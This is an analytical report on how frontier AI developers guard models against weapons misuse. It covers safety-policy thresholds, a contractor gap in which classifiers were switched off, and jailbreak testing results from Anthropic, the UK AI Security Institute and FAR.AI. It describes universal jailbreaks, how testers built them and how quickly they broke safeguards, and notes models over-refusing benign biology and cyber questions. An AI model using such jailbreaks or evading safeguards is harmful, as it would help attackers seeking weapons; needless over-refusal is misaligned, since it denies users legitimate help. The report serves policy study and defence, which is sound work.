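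Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. This offers limited reassurance, because it allows for as many as 18 to 36 days of access over a six-month project. A patient person could save up questions and ask dozens of them on those days. Laboratory work raises new questions whenever a step fails, so the gaps would slow an attacker down, but a delay of a week or two matters little to someone with months to spend. Anthropic's stronger argument is that most jailbreaks its testers found also degraded Claude's answers, in many cases severely.

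The argument, like OpenAI's reliance on account bans, is weakest if an attacker needs only a short conversation. Someone might get a useful plan from Claude in one session and then follow it for months without using the model again. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility and said its protection against such cases was lower, but it left them out of its main analysis because it thought sustained advice would help an attacker far more.

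ASL-3 is therefore better at reducing the number of people who can get help than at stopping the most capable of them. In its revision history, Anthropic attributes the CBRN-3 danger to "large numbers of users" gaining access to an unguarded model, which supports this reading. ASL-3 is a real obstacle for someone who needs constant tutoring and relies on other people's jailbreaks, but a much smaller one for a trained biologist stuck on one step. Monitoring may catch either of them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted, but detected cases cannot show how many went unnoticed.

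### Version 3 and the end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". This commitment applied whatever other companies did. *Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with company plans, public goals and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. The table follows *Version 3.4*, in force since 8 July 2026.

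| Subject | What version 3.4 says | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against help with known weapons | Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Company commitment, though the details may change |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Developers should make a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably and sustainably defeat their safeguards | Industry recommendation, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee |
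| Safeguards against help with novel weapons | Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Company commitment |
| Jailbreaks by well-resourced attackers seeking novel weapons | Such attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably | Industry recommendation only |
| Finding jailbreaks | Anthropic's own red-teamers should become better at this than its bounty hunters | Public goal |
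| Risk Reports | Anthropic will publish one every three to six months | Company commitment |
| Delaying a model | Anthropic will delay in two specified situations | Conditional commitment |

The policy commits Anthropic to a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. The policy defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so a model that could help design a new biological weapon would not trigger either commitment unless it also met that definition. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the decision to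 the company.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

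Critics consider the dropped promise to have been the core of the policy. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written shortly before Claude Opus 4 launched, describes that core as a commitment not to release a model found to be too risky until it had sufficient protection. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel later criticised the change too. The old promise was valuable because it did not depend on what competitors did. Every developer can point to a less careful rival, so if they all reason as Anthropic does, none will hold back a risky model.

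In Anthropic's favour, a promise that a company expects to break under pressure gives little protection, and withdrawing it openly is more honest than keeping it. But Anthropic withdrew its promise before the pressure it feared had arrived, and it did not set a point at which a jailbreak problem alone would force it to stop.

The policy now relies heavily on Risk Reports, each of which must describe the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic can change a safeguard described in an earlier report and still comply with the policy if it reports the change. It must disclose when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their contribution looks small beside that of rivals' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to proceed,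 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks for it. Weapons risks alone do not make review mandatory.

### CB-1 and CB-2

The current policy has two weapons thresholds. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Both cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas the older CBRN-3 threshold also covered radiological and nuclear ones.

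A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold is close to CBRN-3, and Anthropic plans to keep the ASL-3 protections for models that reach it.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The relevant attacker is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace an expert the team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. The team must be able to complete the whole process with the model's help, from designing the agent to spreading it. The team's abilities with the model are compared with what it could have done using the best AI models of 2023.

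Anthropic's assessment changed quickly in 2026. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help well-resourced teams produce novel weapons. In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

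Those two findings are compatible only because of how Anthropic now defines CB-2. The company revised the threshold on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before the Mythos 5 card, to "better track the threat model of concern", as Anthropic (2026) put it in its record of policy updates. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the older wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. The new wording requires that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. It seems Mythos 5 could have crossed the older threshold.

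Distinguishing the two makes sense because speeding up a team that already has a leading specialist is less dangerous than giving that specialist's abilities to every team that lacks one. The revision also widened the threshold in one respect, because the February report had described the danger as damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. But Anthropic narrowed the test of ability just as its models were approaching it, so CB-2 judgments from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

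Anthropic recommends that a model above the CB-2 threshold withstand jailbreaks even by well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 is officially below that threshold, so the recommendation does not yet apply to it. But Anthropic judges that a jailbreak that preserved the model's abilities could significantly help such attackers.

Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. It was less sure how much the model might speed up work by people who already had expertise. Anthropic also concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that this conclusion depends heavily on labor-intensive tests and calls for third-party evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May. Because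 the judgment was close, it matters that Anthropic both sells the model and runs most of the tests.

### The gap that Anthropic found in 2026

The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that a large group of contractors had used Claude without the biological classifiers from May 2025, when ASL-3 began, until April 2026. The contractors rated or tested Claude's answers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where a setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers described by CB-1.

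Anthropic had assumed that a determined attacker would need to find a lasting jailbreak, steal the model or misuse a trusted customer's access. It now believes that an attacker could probably have taken a job with a vendor instead, for example as a red-teamer. That person would not have had to defeat the classifiers, and the monitoring meant to catch misuse was not recording the conversations.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly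 because most conversations were short. The evidence is fairly good, but the conclusion depends on how well Claude recognised dangerous requests.

In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained the problem within 90 minutes, and closed the access path the same day.

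The disclosures count in favour of Risk Reports, since Anthropic published details that outsiders could hardly have discovered. It also raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February, from very low to low. But the February Risk Report had missed the gap while it was still open, because Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms a source of risk. The 2025 Safeguards Report had promised to check whether the safeguards worked consistently wherever people used the models.

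Anthropic now thinks it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August report repeatedly concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to demand an outside review, but The Next Web reported that the trust had not used that power.

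## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, rewrote their safety frameworks between April and June 2026. Google DeepMind added a second, lower threshold for weapons. Meta made its thresholds easier to reach and published an example of the refusal rate it expects from a dangerous model. xAI dropped its only limit for answers about biology and chemistry.

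### Google DeepMind's two weapons thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, has one main threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, for all four kinds of CBRN weapon. A model reaches this level if it "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and the uplift results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI.

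Google DeepMind's framework does not include the reference scenarios or a number of deaths that would count as "severe", whereas OpenAI gives a number. Google DeepMind also describes attackers by their resources but not their training. A virologist with little money fits the description as well as a beginner does, so this threshold could cover people whom OpenAI's and Anthropic's novice-based thresholds exclude.

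Version 3.1 added a Tracked Capability Level below the Critical one. A model reaches this new level if its help to the same actors creates a material risk of CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google DeepMind must now assess such a model's residual risk before general release, even if the model could not contribute to a catastrophe.

Google has since applied both levels to its newest model, with a separate CBRN assessment for each in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". But the summary covers several kinds of risk, so this does not establish that Argon reached a weapons threshold.

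### The case Google DeepMind must make before release

For a model at either level, Google DeepMind develops safeguards, tests how robust they are and assesses the remaining risk. The safeguards may include account moderation, bug bounties, and finding and patching jailbreaks. At the Critical level the company must add a safety case, an "assessable argument" that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. It releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

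The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no committee or executive. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the framework's lower levels as an improvement but calls the governance section thin and notes that external accountability remains limited.

Google DeepMind suggests that a model's refusal rate and its resistance to jailbreaks could together show that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards. The company may also consider the size of the release, the record of past misuse and the models already available elsewhere. If a rival's model is at the same level and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk.

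OpenAI promises in its clause on rivals to announce such a decision and to stay more protective than the rival, but Google DeepMind promises neither. A second poorly guarded model can still add risk, because an attacker who loses access to the first can switch to the second.

Google DeepMind commits to very little if safeguards fail after release. It "may" update its assessments, safety cases and safeguards in response to monitoring or incidents. If it materially changes a safety case, it will submit the new version for internal review, but a model that has reached only the lower level has no safety case. The company sets no deadline for patching a jailbreak and no condition for withdrawing a model. It expects to detect changes that invalidate its risk assessment, but does not say what it would then do about a model already in use.

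Google DeepMind says it will "aim to" share information with governments if a model at the Critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could fit that description, but Google DeepMind would decide whether it did.

These requirements apply only to releases outside the company. Google DeepMind relies on background checks and access restrictions to prevent misuse by its own staff, and considers further measures unnecessary for now. It defines internal releases as those restricted to Google employees, so the requirements should apply when an outside vendor's contractors have access to a model. But Google DeepMind could overlook contractors' access, as Anthropic did on its feedback platforms.

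### Meta's outcomes and refusal target

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, last revised on 7 April 2026, starts from the catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent. Three involve chemical or biological weapons:

- People with low or moderate skills obtain known weapons with a medium impact.
- Highly skilled people obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents.
- Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities.

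Meta labels these outcomes CB 1 to CB 3, but they do not correspond to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. Each outcome has at least one threat scenario. In one for CB 1, small groups with low or moderate skills learn enough to "succeed at complex chemical or biological workflows". Like OpenAI, Meta has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons.

Meta rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, meaning the model would be a material factor. It rates a model Critical if continued development alone could contribute that much, or if releasing the model could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release.

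Until April, unique enablement was the main test for both levels. Few models could be the one essential factor in an attack, so the new wording should bring more models under the rules. At the same time, Meta softened the measure for a Critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a High model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may still develop a Critical model only if the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", so the change is smaller than it looks. But Meta has dropped its earlier promise, quoted by METR, to "stop development" if it could not mitigate a Critical model's risks.

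Meta also uses two baselines. When it decides which outcomes to include, it asks whether attackers could already achieve them without general-purpose AI. In its uplift studies, however, the control group may use "existing AI models" as well as textbooks and the internet, so this second baseline rises as models improve.

Before releasing a High model, Meta requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards resist attacks well enough to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. For a model that runs on Meta's own servers, testers must assume a competent attacker who uses the latest manual and automated jailbreaks. Meta gives one numerical example, based on BioTIER, a test that includes information that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. Meta may raise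 these thresholds if the model or the planned release is more dangerous.

Meta's Chief AI Officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk under that officer, decides whether to release the model. Meta then publishes a preparedness report with its test results, the attacks it tried and its reasons for the decision, though it may redact parts. An outsider who hears of a jailbreak can therefore check whether Meta had tested that kind of attack.

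After release, Meta will monitor the safeguards and promptly update the report if new circumstances materially change its risk assessment. For models above the moderate level, it also promises to "ensure consistent refusal" against known state-of-the-art attacks. This seems to commit Meta to fixing known jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with a target that lets a model under attack give unsafe answers 60% of the time. Meta sets no deadline for a fix and, like Google DeepMind, no condition for withdrawing the model.

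### How xAI dropped its limit

In a February draft, xAI (2025) left the benchmarks and thresholds for malicious use to a future version. By 30 December, xAI (2025) would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. METR noted the same month that xAI relied on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most developers. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June contains no such limit.

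xAI's framework also contains no capability threshold for CBRN weapons. It refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but does not publish them. xAI will release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable with a margin of safety, and it bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. The framework does not specify who makes this judgment. xAI may apply strict tests internally, but outsiders cannot hold the company to them because they are unpublished.

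xAI also changed when its "heightened safeguards" apply. In December they covered requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of contributing to weapons of mass destruction, among other dangers. They now cover requests that show an intent to develop, use or spread such weapons. A person using a jailbreak will usually hide that intent, so a safeguard that depends on recognising it may fail when xAI most needs it.

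The company still uses classifiers for questions on CBRN topics, which could catch a disguised request by recognizing its subject. But it no longer publishes the list of restricted steps that its filters covered in December, such as acquiring listed pathogens and evading supply-chain controls.

xAI is more explicit than Google DeepMind or Meta about what it could do after a failure. It names jailbreaks as a particular focus and says that it will investigate critical incidents. It may then revoke users' accounts, or "temporarily fully shut down" a system if keeping it running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a risk. Neither of the other two companies lists a shutdown as a response to misuse. But xAI does not commit to either step. In December it also listed notifying law enforcement of an imminent threat as an option. It now promises to send incident reports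 to the authorities when the law requires it.

### What a refusal rate can show

A published refusal target is useful because people can see when a company misses it. The company can also compare refusal rates across versions of a model on the same questions to see if a new one has become easier to misuse. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. xAI's old limit required the model to withhold answers to more than 95% of restricted questions, and Meta's example requires 80%, but the two companies used different tests, and borderline questions produce lower scores than blatant ones.

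An average can also hide a universal jailbreak. Suppose Meta tried ten attacks, and the model refused 45% of questions under nine of them and none under the tenth. The average would be 40.5%, just above Meta's 40% threshold, even though the tenth attack worked every time. Meta's wording, "against all adversarial attacks", could instead mean that the model must refuse at least 40% of questions under each attack, in which case this model would fail. The framework does not specify which reading is correct.

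A refusal rate also does not show how easily a persistent attacker could succeed. If someone needed ten answers and had a 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten on the first attempt would be about 0.6%. With three attempts at each question, it would rise to about 52%. These figures ignore account bans and assume that every attempt is independent. They overstate the danger if a model that refuses a question once tends to refuse it again. The test may also give trivial and decisive answers equal weight.

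A model could score 100% by refusing every question about biology, so testers also need to know how often it answers legitimate ones. When LatchBio tested Grok 4.6, it combined the two rates in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either rate is low. This score can still hide a difference in how many dangerous questions models answer. With equal weights, a model that refuses 60% of dangerous questions and answers every routine one scores 75%. A model that achieves 75% on both gets the same score, although it answers only 25% of dangerous questions, compared with 40% for the first. In its account of the results, xAI also analyses the refusal rate separately, which avoids this problem.

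### The three frameworks compared

| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Meta, version 2 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Critical level: uplift causing "additional expected harm at severe scale". Tracked level: risk of "significant but not severe harm" | High: release "could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Critical: development alone could, or release could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | None published |
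| Whose uplift counts | "Low to medium resourced actors", novice or expert | Low- and moderate-skill actors for known medium-impact weapons, high-skilled actors for high-impact ones | Malicious actors, with no skill level given |
| Standard of proof | Acceptable residual risk, with a safety case at the Critical level | "Strong additional evidence" that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, with 80% and 40% refusal as an example | Acceptable risk with a safety margin, by "overall judgment" |
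| Decision-maker | An unnamed "governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Not named |
| Response to a failure after release | May update safeguards and assessments, and will review material changes to a safety case | Will maintain refusals against known attacks and update its report if the risk assessment materially changes | Will investigate, and may revoke accounts or shut the system down temporarily |

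### A beginner and a known agent

Suppose a developer tests a new model without safeguards by having beginners attempt a harmless stand-in for the work needed to make a known biological agent. In this invented example, one in 20 beginners succeeds with textbooks and the internet, six in 20 succeed if they can also use existing AI models, and eight in 20 succeed with the new model.

Google DeepMind would compare eight attacks with one, because its baseline excludes generative AI. Assuming the beginners count as "low to medium resourced", the company would have to judge how much harm the extra attacks could do. It would need a safety case if it expected severe harm, but the residual risk assessment would be enough if it expected only significant harm. Either way, it could still cite the existing models as a reason its own release added little risk.

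If Meta ran the test as an uplift study, it would compare eight with six. It would rate the model High if it considered the difference a material contribution, though reasonable people could disagree about that. Meta's outcomes also don't exactly cover a beginner with a high-impact agent. Its outcome for less skilled attackers covers medium-impact weapons, while its outcomes for high-impact weapons cover only highly skilled attackers. But a model that could help with a high-impact agent could almost certainly help with a medium-impact one too, so Meta should still rate it High.

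xAI specifies neither a baseline nor a level of skill. It would have to evaluate the model and find the risk acceptable before release, but nobody could predict its decision from the framework.

After the developer adds safeguards, the model refuses 85% of dangerous questions when it is not under attack and an average of 45% when it is. It would meet Meta's example if Meta averages the results across attacks. Under xAI's December framework, a similar result on the company's own test would have blocked the release, because the model would have answered 15% of the restricted questions. Google DeepMind and xAI could now use these scores to justify either releasing the model or withholding it.

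If a universal jailbreak began to circulate three weeks after a model's release, Google DeepMind would have to review any material change to the safety case for a model at the Critical level. Meta would have to work on restoring the refusals, and update its report if the jailbreak materially changed its risk assessment. xAI would have to investigate, and could ban users or shut the system down. None of the three has set a deadline for a fix, and any of them could leave the model available while working on one.

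## How well safeguards held up in systematic testing

In 2026, the best-protected models withstood large sets of prepared attacks that easily broke some rival models. But skilled testers who could adapt their attacks broke the best-protected models too, sometimes within hours. How safe a model looks therefore depends heavily on who tested it and what they counted.

### What the tests measure

Testers use five main measures of robustness, which is how well a model's safeguards resist jailbreaks.

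| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of red-teaming | How long people searched, or how long a success took them | The testers' skill, tools and motivation |
| Number of attempts | How much the testers tried | Variety, since a thousand small changes to one idea count as much as a thousand ideas |
| Cost per jailbreak found | How cheaply an attacker with the same tools could succeed | The cost of building those tools, and the cost of a different method |
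| Share of forbidden requests answered | How much a jailbreak opens up | Whether the answers are correct, and whether they include the ones an attacker needs |
| False refusals | How often the safeguards block legitimate requests | Which users they block, if the rate covers all traffic |

Testers also differ in how they define a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's strictest definition requires answers to all eight of its test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the non-profit FAR.AI, requires success on 75% of the forbidden requests in one field, such as chemistry. A jailbreak that worked on seven questions out of eight would count as universal under FAR.AI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

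A high jailbreak success rate doesn't show that the answers are any good, because some jailbreaks make a model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions. It normally answered 74% correctly, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. Developers can't count on this drop in accuracy, since Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

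*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, measured both dangerous answers and refusals of harmless prompts. It paired each of 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime with a harmless version, which made it possible to tell whether a safeguard blocked dangerous requests specifically or refused harmless ones too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risk and 22 out of 100 for false refusals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and 1.4. Both models are now old, and a fixed set of prompts cannot show what a persistent attacker would find.

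### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first published classifier system had one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested it over thousands of hours of red-teaming in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to use in a real product. Further testing revealed new ways to bypass this type of system.

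In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a replacement that evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. A first check, which takes very little compute, monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more compute, and the system uses both scores to determine whether to block the answer. Anthropic tested this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, after trying three other designs on earlier models. For each design, it paid red-teamers to look for a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer eight questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

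| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, answered all eight | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. This is the best result of the four designs, but the numbers are small. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the attempts were independent, red-teamers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. This is therefore suggestive evidence that the final system is better than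 the first, and very weak evidence that it is better than the two intermediate designs. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments during the series, which makes the comparison less exact.

For the third design, nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no such discovery for the final system. Still, paid volunteers' failure to find one is weaker evidence of what a well-equipped team could do.

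The final system refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% refused in 2025, but its newer version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the final architecture. The 0.05% is also an average across all Claude users, very few of whom ask about pathogens. If one request in 1,000 came from a legitimate biologist working on a sensitive topic, the safeguards could refuse half of those requests and the overall refusal rate could still be 0.05%.

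This became a practical problem with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with stricter safeguards. When its classifiers flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" triggered this switch. In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately blocks many benign and low-risk requests as a "safety margin", which it widened for Fable 5. In September, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its successor, Fable 5.1, caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Developers that report only jailbreak results omit how often their safeguards block harmless requests.

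### The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, often works with developers before a release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but also large improvements in safeguards. For some kinds of malicious request, one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier.

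The effort needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject of the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had concentrated on a narrow set of dangers. Observers may therefore learn nothing about a model's biological safeguards from a jailbreak that spreads on social media a day after its release, or about its other safeguards from a strong result in biology.

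In April 2026, the Institute tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that the Institute's experts had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not check whether the final version worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

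OpenAI released the model anyway, after its Safety Advisory Group found the cyber safeguards sufficient. OpenAI has published no minimum number of red-teaming hours, so a jailbreak found in six hours and an unverified fix did not break any stated rule. Outside red-teamers whom OpenAI had hired separately also found cyber jailbreaks, and OpenAI had evidence that its final safeguards blocked all the serious ones it had verified. That evidence shows that OpenAI fixed known attacks, but not how long an expert would need to find a new one.

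The biological results for GPT-5.5 were more reassuring, though they came mainly from OpenAI. Expert red-teamers could get the model itself to fail after sustained effort, but a separate classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks, and the final combination of safeguards blocked the jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology but did not systematically test its resistance to jailbreaks, and it remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get through. OpenAI also opened a bounty for universal biological jailbreaks. The Institute's six-hour result applies to cyberattacks and does not measure how long it would take to get help with a pathogen.

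*GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, summarises OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6. The Institute again found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long agent tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI says it reproduced the reported attacks and added protections against them.

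The Institute also found a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. The focus on agent tasks suggests that this jailbreak also concerned cybersecurity. The extra days matter because a single answer about a software flaw is less useful to an attacker than a model that keeps working on an attack until it succeeds. Anthropic's wider safety margin makes it harder to pass off a dangerous cyber request as harmless, but that does not establish whether this jailbreak would still have worked on the released model.

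### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The Institute usually tests one developer's safeguards at a time, so its results are hard to turn into a ranking. To produce one, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on competing models. In the week of 29 June 2026, Timm and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and three models that already had, or would soon have, a successor. In the week of 13 July, they tested the newer Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5.

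Researchers collected 67 known jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, which could form more than 100 million combinations. They chose 1,000 of these at random. An experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from components that tend to work, without tailoring them to any model.

The researchers tried these attacks on forbidden requests in five fields: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first ran each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it from that field if it succeeded on fewer than half. They ran the remaining attacks on 24 more requests and applied the same 50% threshold. An attack counted as universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that field.

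| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |

Expert guidance made attacks much more likely to be universal. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Many of these attacks share components, so they are not really separate discoveries, but someone who already knew which components to use would rarely have needed more than a few tries.

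### How far to trust the prices and zeros

The average costs cover payments to the developers for running the models, but not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues therefore use them to compare models, and warn that they are not what an ordinary attacker would pay. They also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants one jailbreak and needs to confirm that it works reliably, counting near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery. In the four fields other than biology, this estimate ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so both are still cheap to break and the ranking stays the same. For biology, the estimate is above $14,200 for both, the same as for the two strongest models.

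FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes the results sound broader than they are. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". The full report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in just one of the five fields, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. The announcement also puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok in the cyberattack field at $24, but the report's more careful estimate is $206.

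The $14,200 figure needs even more caution because it mostly reflects how extensively FAR.AI searched. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, so it calculated how rare one would have to be for its search to miss it, and how much it would cost to find one that rare by the same method. If the researchers had run twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled without any change in the models.

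The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, which fits Davies's finding that developers protect biology best. Grok also seems to have improved in biology, since the expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model did no better, and in some cases did worse.

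But FAR.AI's grading system may have missed some biological jailbreaks. FAR.AI used another AI model to judge whether each attack had succeeded, then had people check 600 of the answers. The automated grader rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but it missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes for every attack, even one that worked on all 72 biological requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold. Even so, a score of zero in biology doesn't rule out a jailbreak that would be very useful to an attacker.

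This problem probably doesn't explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The human reviewers also read 100 answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second look they found no successful jailbreaks. Those were older models, but the result suggests that the companies' safeguards stopped most of these attacks.

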